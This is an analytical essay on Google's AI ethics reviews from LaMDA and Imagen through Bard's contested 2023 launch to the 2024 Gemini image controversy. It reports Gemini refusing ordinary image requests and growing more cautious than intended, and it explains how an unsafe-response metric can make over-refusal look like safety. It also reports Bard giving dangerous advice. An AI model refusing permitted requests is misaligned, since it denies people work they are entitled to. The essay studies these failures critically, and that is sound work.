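The count of eleven reviews does not show how thorough any of them were, though together they may have amounted to extraordinary scrutiny. Google might have held a new review for each version of the model or each proposed use, in which case the count would partly reflect how many things its staff wanted to do with LaMDA. Google did not publish the separate findings or report whether any review ended in a refusal.

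One use did reach people outside the company, who could try experimental applications built on LaMDA in an online space called AI Test Kitchen. Google classed it as a launch and wrote that it had "entailed multiple reviews", so the 2021 rule seems to have applied even to a restricted trial.

A trial of this kind gives reviewers an option between approval and refusal. Google could learn how outsiders used the model, and what they could provoke it into producing, without putting it into a product that millions of people relied on. The disadvantage is that volunteers know an experiment may go wrong, so they may be more suspicious of its answers than people using a familiar product would be.

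### Pictures without people

Google's case study of Imagen and Parti is the fullest published account of a review from this period. It begins with the AI Principles reviewers' warning that if users could freely generate pictures of people, they could make deepfakes, pornography, scenes of violence between people, and images that reinforced harmful stereotypes.

Google responded by blocking all pictures of people in the first tests, even though only its own staff were taking part. The rule made the models much less useful, but it was fairly easy to understand, and nobody had to judge which pictures of people were acceptable.

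Google noted that the restriction disappointed the testers, especially because similar models from other companies could generate people. Competition was thus already influencing the discussion before Google had released anything.

The researchers then looked for a way to allow some pictures of people. They generated 20,000 images of human faces and tested whether existing software could detect and block the photorealistic ones, meaning faces that might belong to or resemble a real person. They concluded that an existing face classifier worked well on generated pictures, although it was not designed for this purpose.

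Google did not publish the classifier's error rate, which makes the result hard to assess. Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. If a filter makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the usual statistical rule is that its true error rate is probably (with 95 percent confidence) below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Even if all 20,000 faces were photorealistic and the classifier caught every one, the error rate could still be as high as 0.015 percent. At that rate, if users of a public service tried to make a million such faces, up to 150 might get through. That may be tolerable, but some users would try to defeat the filter, and a test on faces that the researchers made themselves is weak evidence of how well it would resist them.

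After the test, the researchers relaxed the rule and let testers generate pictures of people as long as no face was photorealistic. Google later allowed photorealistic people, which led to the trouble with Gemini in 2024.

Google acknowledged that the compromise dealt with only part of the problem. It reduced the risk that someone would mistake a generated person for a real one, but it did nothing about stereotypes, since a cartoon can also show every nurse as a woman.

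Google also had product experts try to provoke harmful results from the models, and it used filters to reject requests that were sexually explicit, hateful, violent or illegal. Researchers working on Imagen, Parti and AI Test Kitchen took part in a roundtable with outside experts on fairness, including staff from the University of California, Berkeley and the research group PolicyLink. After this work, Google still decided not to release Imagen.

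### Why Google held Imagen back

Saharia and colleagues had already given their reasons in May 2022, when they announced that they would not release the code or a public demonstration. Parti's researchers also withheld their models, code and data for the time being.

The first reason for withholding Imagen was the risk of misuse, including harassment and misinformation. Another was its training data. Google had trained Imagen on roughly 860 million pairs of pictures and captions, nearly half of them from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. The researchers had filtered part of their data, but an outside audit of LAION had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

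The researchers also found signs of bias in Imagen's pictures. The model tended to give people lighter skin and to depict professions in line with Western gender stereotypes. The researchers saw social and cultural bias in pictures of objects, events and activities as well, so leaving people out of the pictures would not have solved the problem. They described their assessments as preliminary and small in scale, published no figures on bias, and left a deeper study for later.

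One of the researchers' reasons for withholding Imagen was that it was worse at depicting people than other subjects. Judges preferred its picture to the real photograph about 39 percent of the time overall, but about 44 percent of the time when the researchers excluded prompts that mentioned people. This is a good reason to keep working on a product, but a weaker ethical reason than the others to withhold it, because unconvincing people make less effective deepfakes.

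Google repeated much of this explanation, often word for word, in its case study at the end of the year. Saharia and colleagues had promised to explore a framework for "responsible externalization", which would let outsiders examine the model without unrestricted access. Google was still exploring it months later, now with guidance from the Responsible Innovation team.

The overlap also makes it hard to tell what the review contributed. In May the researchers called withholding Imagen "our decision" and thanked three colleagues for help with responsible AI practices. In the case study, Google presented the same decision as the outcome of an AI Principles review. The reviewers may have persuaded the researchers before May or endorsed a choice the researchers had already made. Google did not say that a reviewer had stopped a team that wanted to release Imagen.

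### What reviewers and executives decided

Google seldom named the person or group responsible for a decision. Its reports and the researchers' papers support the following division:

| Decision | Who made it | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| No large language model may launch without a full review (2021) | The ATRC | None given |
| No pictures of people, even in internal tests | Not named, but it followed the reviewers' warning | Deepfakes, pornography, violence and stereotypes |
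| People allowed if no face is photorealistic | The researchers, apparently | The classifier test and the testers' disappointment |
| No public release of Imagen | The researchers in May, Google after its review | Misuse, training data, bias and weak pictures of people |
| Put testing and safeguards for LaMDA ahead of speed (2022) | The ATRC | Ethical risks weighed against business opportunities |

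The reviewers' clearest contribution was identifying harms early enough to change how Google tested the image models. The executives' role is clearest with LaMDA. Google wrote that the ATRC had chosen to put responsible development, testing and guardrails "above speeding the technology to market". Reviewers could advise against a launch, but by this account the executives decided how long to delay it.

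Google probably wanted to protect its reputation or its existing business, though it did not say so. People used its search engine because they trusted the results, and a chatbot that often made unsupported claims could damage that trust. A concern for factual accuracy would have led to the same decision, so an outsider cannot tell which motive persuaded the executives.

### Caution or a lost lead

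Google's position was that caution had served it well. In *Responsible AI*, Croak and Gennai (January 2023) argued that "responsibly and ethically developed products become successful products". Jen Gennai directed Responsible Innovation, and Marian Croak led the company's technical research on responsible AI. Both were defending their own work, and Croak had also co-written the LaMDA paper.

Their view has reasonable support. LaMDA had weaknesses, some of which Google's researchers had measured. The image models had problems that nobody yet knew how to measure properly, let alone fix. The delay gave Google time to try filters and to learn, for instance, that it did not need to ban every picture of a person.

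Noam Shazeer, another author of the LaMDA paper, saw the matter differently. He said in a 2023 interview that large companies faced too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. He and Daniel De Freitas had left Google by the time the paper appeared, and they founded Character.AI, which offered the public chatbots of a kind Google would not release. Shazeer too had an interest, since he was promoting his company.

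His explanation is more about reputation than ethics, and events partly support the complaint. Google had a capable chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its researchers believed that Imagen was better than DALL-E 2. But a good research model isn't necessarily ready to be a product, and an earlier release might have embarrassed Google sooner instead of giving it a lead.

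Google's restraint also gave the public only limited protection. Holding Imagen back kept Google from contributing to the harm, but its testers knew that they could generate images of people with other companies' models, and so did anyone who wanted to make a deepfake. The longer rivals offered similar tools, the less the public gained from Google's refusal and the more it put the company at a disadvantage. Google's executives had put safeguards for LaMDA ahead of speed when that disadvantage was still small. In 2023 they released Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA.

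## The release of Bard in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which its executives had held back for more testing. On March 21, 2023, Google opened Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, to people in the United States and Britain. Between the two releases, Google sped up its ethics reviews and loosened its standards for some products, and two of its reviewers reportedly tried to stop Bard's launch.

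Much of this account comes from reporting by The New York Times and Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed employees, internal documents and a recording. Google responded to the reporters in short statements and described its reviews more fully in a progress update at the end of 2023.

### From ChatGPT to Bard

Google's plans changed within nine days of ChatGPT's release, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). On a Friday in December, apparently December 9, Kent Walker told four employees to redo the slides they had spent weeks preparing for a meeting of the ATRC, the council of senior executives. Sundar Pichai had decided to get a set of AI products ready immediately. Walker, by then president of global affairs as well as chief legal officer, had to persuade the council to drop its usual caution.

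The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, according to a January 2023 New York Times report that Khaleej Times reprinted. The executives looked at plans for products due at Google's conference in May, including an image generator and a third version of AI Test Kitchen. Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, attended what was probably the same meeting and described it to her staff. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times investigation, quotes a recording of her account. In her telling, Walker told the executives "This is the company priority", asked for their concerns, and added "Let's get in line." Gennai also said that he told them to fast-track AI projects, and that some replied that they would maintain safety standards.

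The recording is unusually good evidence because Gennai was describing the meeting to her own team rather than to the press, but it is still her version of what Walker said. If she reported his words fairly, the executives who could overrule the reviewers knew what the chief executive wanted months before anyone finished assessing Bard.

Google feared for its search business because people might ask a chatbot the questions they used to type into a search engine. Pichai declared a "code red", and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin returned for several meetings on AI strategy. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. It reportedly gave its AI staff 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz. Sissie Hsiao, one of the executives in charge of Bard, later described the aim as "quality over speed, but fast".

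Google announced Bard on February 6 as an "experimental conversational A.I. service" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft launched its own chatbot in the Bing search engine the next day, and Google demonstrated Bard in Paris on February 8, according to the timeline in *Google Bard* (Thompson, 2023).

Google also asked about 80,000 employees to try Bard before its release, according to Futurism's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. According to the investigation's full text in Insurance Journal, one tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people viewed a message an employee posted in February that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch".

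These complaints don't measure how often Bard made errors, because Google had asked people to look for problems and reporters quoted the worst ones. But advice that could kill someone is a serious fault even if it is rare, and by these accounts the testers found it without much trouble.

Google began offering access to Bard through a waitlist on March 21 (Liedtke, 2023, *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*). Pichai warned employees that things would go wrong and promised to learn from users' feedback (Fortune, 2023).

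That October, the US Justice Department argued in its antitrust case that Google had held back generative AI to protect its search monopoly. According to Fortune (2023), Google replied that it had delayed because it was concerned about harm to society and releasing the technology had not yet seemed responsible. Three people gave this argument some support when they told the Times that Google had considered Meena, a similar chatbot it announced in 2020, too risky to release. But if LaMDA was not ready in 2022, Google needed to explain what had made Bard ready by March 2023. Reporting on those months covers competition much more than improvements in accuracy.

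### What the faster reviews shortened

The January report, based on a slide presentation the Times had seen, described three changes to Google's approvals. A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Google would also find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

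Only the Green Lane was directly about time, and press accounts differ on what it shortened. The Times wrote about quicker approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the Times, wrote that Google had proposed to shorten "the process of assessing and mitigating potential harms", which would also mean less time to find and fix problems. The Times account is closer to the original document, so it is safer to conclude only that Google wanted faster approvals. Neither report gave the length of a review before or after the change, or named a step that Google had dropped.

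Self-review was a smaller change, since product teams had already been responsible for the first assessment in 2021. Google wrote in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) that it was moving AI reviews into its general system for managing business risk, which provided a basis for "first-line reviews", and that it had written self-service guides for teams. This fits the Times report, though Google presented the change as a way to handle more reviews rather than to speed up approval.

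The change in how much risk Google would accept probably mattered most, because a fast review can still apply a strict standard. For the planned demonstration of a search chatbot, Google's priorities included getting facts right and eliminating misinformation. For other products, it set the lower goal of curbing hateful, dangerous and false content rather than preventing it.

According to an analysis that Google compiled, its tools were worse at recognizing hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content than people were, and worse than OpenAI said its own tools were. Google was accepting more harmful content even though it had evidence that its filters were behind a competitor's.

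Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. At a team meeting in December 2022, Gennai said a product might not have to reach 99 percent on fairness, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, Bloomberg reported. Child safety still required 100 percent.

Bloomberg did not explain what the percentages measured. If they were the share of tests a product passed, lowering the threshold from 99 to 85 percent would allow 15 failures in every 100 tests instead of one, and lowering it to 80 percent would allow 20. Gennai was speaking loosely and may not have been announcing a fixed rule, but even as a rough guide this was a large concession.

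Workers also told Bloomberg that safety and ethics staff had been instructed not to obstruct generative AI tools or try to have them cancelled. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied the AI Principles. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs.

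Some employees welcomed the new pace. They thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. One former employee recalled that Google's best models had previously been so hard to access that its engineers often experimented with other companies' models instead. But the employees who thought Google had gone too far were often the ones whose job was to assess the risks, and several of them said speaking up had become futile.

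### The dispute over the risk evaluation

In March 2023, two reviewers from Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the reviewers had recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards. The two people said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. She said in an email that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration."

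Bloomberg reported later in April that Gennai had overruled the evaluation, also citing people familiar with the matter. She replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the result to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. By her account, those leaders approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

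Both sides agree that Gennai's reviewers wrote an evaluation, that she changed it, and that Google launched Bard soon afterwards. In the replies that the newspapers published, Gennai did not deny removing a recommendation against the launch. Her explanation that it was not the reviewers' role to make one suggests that she probably removed one.

They disagree about the risks themselves, but both descriptions of Gennai's edits could be accurate. Google's 2022 framework scored each harm by its magnitude, likelihood and frequency, so an editor could lengthen the list of harms while lowering the scores. In a hypothetical example, if the reviewers had listed three harms at 60 points each and Gennai's version had five at 25, her list would be longer but less alarming. Neither newspaper published either version of the document.

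Gennai may also have had good reasons for her changes. The head of a review team has to correct its mistakes, and a reviewer who assumed that Bard would open to everyone at once might have overestimated the danger of a limited launch. Gennai did not say which assumptions were wrong, so it is impossible to judge whether her changes were fair.

Bloomberg's word "overruled" may overstate Gennai's responsibility. If her account is right, senior executives made the final decision. She did not name the group, but her description matches Google's description of the ATRC, so it was probably the council or some of its members.

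It is unclear whether those executives knew that two reviewers wanted to block the launch. Gennai said she escalated "the resulting analysis", which suggests they received her version. She may have told them about the recommendation separately. If she didn't, they went against it without knowing about it, because the analysis they received left out the most important part of the reviewers' findings.

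Her argument about experiments is harder to accept. Google's 2022 descriptions of the process included non-approval as a possible outcome and made no exception for experiments. AI Test Kitchen was also an experiment, and Google had treated it as a launch that needed several reviews. Google may have had an unpublished internal rule for experiments. Even so, reviewers could list Bard's dangers but not recommend against releasing it, which made their review advisory.

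Bard did have a review, so Google seems to have met the letter of the ATRC's 2021 rule for language models.

The evidence against Gennai has limits. The newspapers may have spoken to the same few people, and employees who lost an argument may describe it unfairly. Gennai, who has since left her post, also had a reputation to protect. But her replies confirm enough of the story to show that the executives did not receive the reviewers' assessment in its original form.

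The reviewers worked in Google's compliance office, so they did not report to the managers building Bard. This independence made little difference once the head of their own team removed the objection.

### What changed in Bard before its release

Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. That is some evidence that the reviewers and other critics had an effect. In the launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called Bard an "early experiment" and admitted that it could present false information confidently. In one of their examples, Bard gave the wrong scientific name for a houseplant.

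The Times reported that Gennai's team had already documented three dangers of chatbots. Bard had measures that addressed each of them, though Google did not say which measures came from the reviewers.

| Danger | Measures in Bard |
|---|---|
| False information | Warnings, several drafts of an answer, and a "Google it" button for checking claims |
| Emotional attachment | Limits on Bard's references to itself as a person, and a cap on the length of conversations |
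| Harassment on a large scale | Rules and filters against abusive content, and tests by staff who tried to break the rules |

Bard's warnings were hard to miss. Engadget's *Google Bard AI hands-on* describes an alert on the site saying that Bard was an experiment and "will not always get it right". But the warning left users to find the mistakes, and someone who already knew the answer would have had little reason to ask. The "Google it" button was more useful because it suggested searches that could expose an error, though users still had to be suspicious enough to click it.

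Google capped the length of Bard conversations because language models are more likely to give strange answers as an exchange gets longer, and many of the oddest responses from Microsoft's Bing chatbot had come at the end of long conversations, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. Google would not say what the limit would be at launch. It later said the cap was also meant to keep people from treating Bard as a person.

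Google's testers found cases in which users might mistake Bard for a human, so the company restricted Bard's use of "I" statements, as Doshi (2023) told the US Senate in November in *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*. In the 2023 update, Google wrote that it also limited Bard's direct or implied claims to be human. Its researchers had worried about the same problem with LaMDA, so the restriction is the best example of an ethical concern leading to a specific product change.

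Before the release, Google also had hundreds of employee volunteers try to make Bard break its rules. Soon afterward, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Bard on 100 false narratives. Its *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023) reported that Bard produced persuasive misinformation on 78 of them. The center campaigns against online hate and misinformation, and it chose the narratives, so the result doesn't measure how often Bard misled ordinary users. It does suggest that the safeguards offered limited protection against someone who wanted false material.

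Google linked the "experiment" label to the debates about risk. Employees told Bloomberg that company leaders had decided on such labels in December, before the reviewers submitted their evaluation, because the public might be more forgiving of an experiment. Both motives may have played a part, since an honest warning helps users and also protects the company when something goes wrong.

If Gennai described the rules correctly, the label that warned the public to be careful also prevented Google's reviewers from recommending against a launch.

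Bard also remained an experiment for a long time. In May, Google announced more than 25 AI products and features at its conference. One passage of the 2023 update dates Bard's "initial launch" to that month, although it had opened in March. Google expanded Bard to 40 languages in July, after consulting policymakers and privacy regulators. In October, *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023) still described it in its title as "an early experiment with generative AI". By December, a version that ran on Google's new Gemini Pro model was available in English in more than 170 countries and territories. Limited access had been a safeguard in March, but it weakened with every expansion, and an exemption that was reasonable for a small trial would have been much harder to justify by the end of the year.

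### More than 500 reviews

Google reported at the end of 2023 that it had "more than doubled" its AI Principles reviews that year, to over 500. Most concerned plans to put generative AI models into products and features. Google also said it conducted reviews "for all generative AI projects".

The second claim differed considerably from what the two employees told Bloomberg in April. They said reviews were mostly voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and AI research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google may have introduced the wider requirement after April, or the employees may have been describing products in general. The company did not say when it began to review every generative AI project, or what counted as a project.

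If Google followed this practice consistently, it also removed the doubt about whether image generators such as Imagen needed a review.

The 2023 total of more than 500 reviews is less impressive next to Google's earlier figures. In 2018, reviewers had completed about four reviews a week, a rate of roughly 200 a year. If the 2023 total was only slightly above 500, the 2022 total was below about 250, not much higher than the 2018 rate. Yet Google wrote in 2022 that its reviewers could learn from thousands of past reviews. At a few hundred a year, they would have completed closer to one thousand. Google probably counted reviews differently at different times, so the doubling may partly reflect a change in what it counted.

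More reviews also require more staff or less time for each review. Google did not publish the number of reviewers or the hours they spent. The guides and first-line reviews may have saved reviewers some work, but they also moved more of the assessment to the teams that wanted to launch.

Google made a stronger claim about fairness, writing that it released generative AI products to the public "only after they have incorporated recommended or conditional mitigations". Before 2023, it had distinguished binding conditions from recommendations that a team could decline. If both were now compulsory, reviewers had gained some power over product design.

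But a mitigation makes a launch safer, and the two Bard reviewers reportedly recommended against launching it at all. Google could have added every filter and warning they suggested and still rejected that recommendation. The company's statement could therefore be true of Bard even if the newspapers were right about the evaluation.

Reviewers did meaningfully restrict Universal Dubbing, a service that translated videos and altered the speaker's lips to match. The technology could also produce convincing deepfakes. Research with the University of Arizona found that the dubbed videos helped people learning English, and reviewers approved the project for research and education under what Google called "a strict gating process". When Google later expanded the service, it gave access only to authorized partners. This was a stronger safeguard than a warning label, although Google did not say that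 anyone had wanted a wider release.

### How to measure the power to refuse

A company can review everything and refuse nothing. The number of projects that reviewers stop depends on four things:

$$S = N \times c \times r \times u$$

Here *N* is the number of projects, *c* the share that are reviewed, *r* the share of reviews in which the reviewers recommend against launch, and *u* the share of those recommendations that senior managers uphold. Google claimed that *c* had reached 100 percent for generative AI but did not publish *r* or *u*.

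**The figures in this table are invented.** They represent a company that doubles its reviews while its managers become less willing to heed them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 500 | 500 |
| Share reviewed | 50% | 100% |
| Reviews | 250 | 500 |
| Recommendations against launch (8% of reviews) | 20 | 40 |
| Share that managers uphold | 50% | 10% |
| Projects stopped | 10 | 4 |

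The company could truthfully report twice as many reviews and complete coverage in the second year, even though its reviewers stopped fewer than half as many projects as in the first. Outsiders would notice this decline only if they knew how often reviewers objected and what happened after they did.

Google could have published those numbers without naming any unreleased product. It could also have reported how many launches the reviewers delayed and for how long, how many cases went to senior executives, and how often the executives sided with the product team. The useful figure for mitigations is the share that someone outside the product team checked before release.

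Even these numbers would need careful interpretation. Reviewers may stop raising objections they expect to lose, which would raise the success rate of the objections that remain. A low refusal rate may also mean that teams have learned to avoid bad proposals. A simple count would give withholding a research model the same weight as blocking a product the chief executive wanted.

The Bard case would also be hard to count. If Google used the reviewers' original evaluation, it would record a recommendation against launch that the executives did not follow. If it used the version that Gennai reportedly edited, it would record a completed review with no objection.

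## Gemini's pictures of people in 2024

In February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini, which it had just renamed from Bard, from generating pictures of people. Users who asked for pictures of Vikings, Nazi soldiers or popes had received images of people whose race or sex was historically inaccurate, and Gemini had refused some ordinary requests. Google's reviewers had been most concerned about deepfakes when they first tested image generators in 2022, but the 2024 complaints had little to do with that danger.

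### The 2023 decision on photorealistic people

In 2022 Google at first kept people out of its generated pictures, even in internal tests, and then allowed them if no face was photorealistic. It loosened this position the next year. In its progress update for 2023, Google used photorealistic pictures of people as an example of the trade-offs in its AI Principles reviews. It weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit of helping small businesses and creators make high-quality content and grow. Google wrote that it had "agreed on an approach" to make "generative AI image technology" available, subject to strict testing and guardrails such as safety classifiers and filters.

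That wording leaves some doubt about what Google decided, because the discussion was about people but the conclusion was about image technology in general. "We" could also mean the reviewers, the executives above them or both. But the example would make little sense if Google had decided to exclude people from generated images, and the feature it launched in early 2024 included pictures of people.

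Google had already started offering image generation to businesses. In 2023, it gave a limited number of Google Cloud customers a trial version of SynthID, a tool that adds a digital watermark to pictures made with Imagen. A watermark is useful against deepfakes because it can help people identify a generated picture.

The risks and guardrails Google listed all concerned pictures that someone might misuse. A classifier can detect and block gore or nudity. It is much less useful when a user asks for a medieval pope and gets a woman in papal robes, because the picture is historically inaccurate but breaks no rule about content.

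### Three weeks in February

Google launched the feature in early February, while the app was still called Bard. Google renamed it Gemini on February 8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

Within three weeks the results had become an embarrassment. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, described Gemini producing pictures of women or people of color when asked for Vikings, Nazis and the Pope. Gemini also refused some requests to depict white people, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that it did so often. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* lists the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square among the political subjects that Gemini would not draw. In one case it replied that it did not want to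 contribute to misinformation or trivialize sensitive topics.

Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people. Much of the anger began on the social network X, whose owner, Elon Musk, joined in. Musk also had an AI company that competed with Google.

Google halted the feature by February 22, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The suspension applied only to pictures of people. Gemini's written answers continued and soon caused trouble too, when the chatbot compared Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's.

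### How the tuning went wrong

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's fullest explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Raghavan wrote that the company had built the feature on an image model called Imagen 2 and then tuned it for the app. The tuning was meant to prevent violent and sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and to make the feature work well for users all over the world.

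The last aim addressed a known weakness of image generators, which tend to repeat patterns in their training data. Imagen's researchers had found in 2022 that their model favored lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes. OpenAI had faced criticism because its tools mostly showed white people in professional roles. If a user asks for football players and always gets players of one ethnicity, the model has added a restriction the user didn't request.

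Google therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people. This caused the first fault, because the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The first two requests below are Raghavan's examples, and the third is one users tried.

| Request | What it leaves open | Effect of showing a range of people |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Almost everything about the person | Corrects the model's habit of showing one type |
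| A white veterinarian with a dog | Sex and age, but not race | Contradicts the request |
| A Viking | Nothing about race in the words, though history narrows it | Produces a false picture of the past |

The third kind of request is the hardest to handle because the system has to recognize that a phrase such as "a Viking" refers to a particular people at a particular time. A simple rule could leave a request unchanged whenever it mentions race, which would work for the veterinarian. But that rule would treat "a Viking" much like "a football player", since neither phrase mentions race.

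Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of. Google might have trained the model on examples of varied groups, or it might have used software to add words to a request before passing it to Imagen 2, so that "a Viking" became "an Asian Viking". The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* treats the pictures as a strong hint of the second method, but not as proof. It calls such fixes "extremely brittle". Adding words at random works for a dog walker but fails for a Viking, and the software cannot distinguish the two cases unless someone has designed it to.

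The second fault, Raghavan wrote, was that "over time" the model became far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive. He did not say whether this happened before or after the launch. A final round of tests could have caught a change during development, but catching a change after the launch would have required Google to keep testing the product while it was in use.

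Raghavan's account also does not fully explain why Gemini seemed to refuse to draw some groups more often than others. A model that treats any mention of race as sensitive should refuse to draw a Black teacher about as readily as a white veterinarian, but users complained mainly about refusals to draw white people. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group.

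### Who reviewed the model and who reviewed the app

Google oversaw its models and the products built from them separately. Google DeepMind, the laboratory the company formed in 2023, had a Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) that reviewed the Gemini models. Other teams were responsible for the app, and Google described those teams in a document about the December 2023 version of Bard.

According to that document, Google's "AI Principles team", probably the Responsible Innovation team, reviewed Bard and assessed its risks. The team recommended more trials by employees and more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. It also took part in the tests, along with a Responsible AI team and the Trust and Safety department, which checked whether the rate of unsafe responses met the goals for launch.

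This version of Bard ran on a language model called Gemini Pro and produced only text. The image feature came two months later and used Imagen 2. A review of Gemini Pro or of the text-only chatbot would therefore not have shown how Imagen 2 drew Vikings.

Raghavan did not say who had reviewed Imagen 2 or the image feature. Google had written that it conducted AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects and put safeguards in place before it launched Bard's updates, so both should have been reviewed. The AI Principles team most likely reviewed the feature as another update to the app, but Google did not confirm this in its explanation.

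Neither Raghavan nor Sundar Pichai, in his message to staff about the fault, said whether any reviewer had flagged it before the launch. Google's public response therefore doesn't establish whether reviewers missed the problem, noticed it but thought it minor, or warned about it and were overruled.

Neither of two press accounts fills this gap convincingly. Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, drawing on interviews with employees, claims that Google knew before the launch that its diversity measures had compromised Gemini's performance. Pirate Wires was openly hostile to those measures, and "Google knew" could mean anything from a formal objection to a complaint between colleagues. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* describes reviewers who called the product unsafe and whose findings Jen Gennai allegedly edited. The details match the dispute over Bard's release in 2023, but the headline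 refers to the launch of Gemini, so readers could easily mistake the article for evidence about the pictures.

### Pichai's message and the new launch procedures

On the evening of February 27, Pichai wrote to employees that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias. He called this "completely unacceptable" and said "we got it wrong". He was referring to written answers as well as pictures. Google confirmed the message to Albergotti, who published it in full.

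Pichai said Google would review what had happened. He promised changes to the company's structure, revised product guidelines, a better launch process, technical recommendations, and thorough evals (standard tests of a model's behavior) and red-teaming (having people try to make the model fail). He did not mention the AI Principles or the teams that applied them, and he did not say who could stop a launch under the improved process.

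In April, Pichai gave slightly more detail in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*. He wrote that Google was "standardizing launch requirements for AI-powered features" and investing more in red-teaming. It was also broadening its evaluations to help make responses accurate and "responsive to our users' prompts", which would cover a model that drew the wrong person or refused to draw one. He also described a reorganization that moved several responsibility teams to other parts of the company.

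The word "standardizing" suggests that requirements had previously varied between products, even though Google had described a company-wide pre-launch process only months earlier. Uniform requirements can keep a product from launching before it is ready only if someone outside the product team checks that it meets them, and Pichai did not assign that job to anyone in particular.

### The return of the feature

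NPR's *Google races to find a solution after AI generator Gemini misses the mark* reported that Google planned to relaunch Gemini's pictures of people within weeks, but it took about six months. In late August 2024, Dave Citron, a product director for Gemini, announced that the feature would return with a new model, Imagen 3, according to NBC Los Angeles.

Google's *New in Gemini*, the announcement itself, set out a gradual release. All users would get Imagen 3, but only subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions would get early access to pictures of people, starting in English. Google excluded three kinds of picture:

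- photorealistic, identifiable individuals;
- depictions of minors;
- excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

These limits were still looser than the 2022 compromise, which let Google's testers generate people only if no face was photorealistic. The August 2024 rule seems to have allowed photorealistic faces as long as they did not depict a particular person.

The three exclusions also had little to do with what went wrong in February. They would not have stopped Gemini from drawing an Asian Viking, who is neither a child nor an identifiable person. For that problem, Google relied on technical improvements to the product, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". It listed these in one sentence and gave no results, so an outsider could not tell how often the new version still got a historical picture wrong. The gradual release offered some protection, since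 fewer people would see a mistake before Google could correct it.

### Too little authority or the wrong test

The failure may have happened because reviewers had too little authority to prevent it. Two reviewers had reportedly recommended against releasing Bard, but Google released it anyway. If a reviewer did warn about Gemini's pictures in January 2024, that warning may have had no more influence. Google was also still under pressure to move quickly, and Albergotti thought the Gemini episode showed how much the race to build generative AI had sped up the company's product development.

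But a reviewer's authority matters only if the reviewer objects, and the claim in Pirate Wires is weak evidence that anyone did. The evidence was much stronger for Bard, where Gennai's replies confirmed part of the story.

The other explanation is that reviewers and testers looked for the wrong failure. The 2023 decision fits this explanation well, because the harms Google recorded were deepfakes and misinformation. Google also defined adversarial testing as giving a model "malicious or inadvertently harmful inputs". A request for a picture of a Viking is neither, so a tester could follow that definition and never make one.

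The way Google measured safety may have hidden the refusals too. For Bard, its teams counted how often the chatbot gave an unsafe response. That rate is

$$U = a \times h$$

where *a* is the share of requests that the model answers and *h* is the share of those answers that are unsafe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 95 percent of requests and 2 percent of its answers are unsafe. Its unsafe rate is 1.9 percent. If it becomes overcautious and answers only 70 percent, the rate falls to 1.4 percent, so it looks safer although it now refuses six times as many requests. Google knew about this trap, since it reported that its safeguards for Gemini Pro's text had caused no perceptible loss of helpfulness. It did not publish a comparable finding for pictures.

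Google co-founder Sergey Brin supported a version of this explanation. He said that Google had "definitely messed up" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*).

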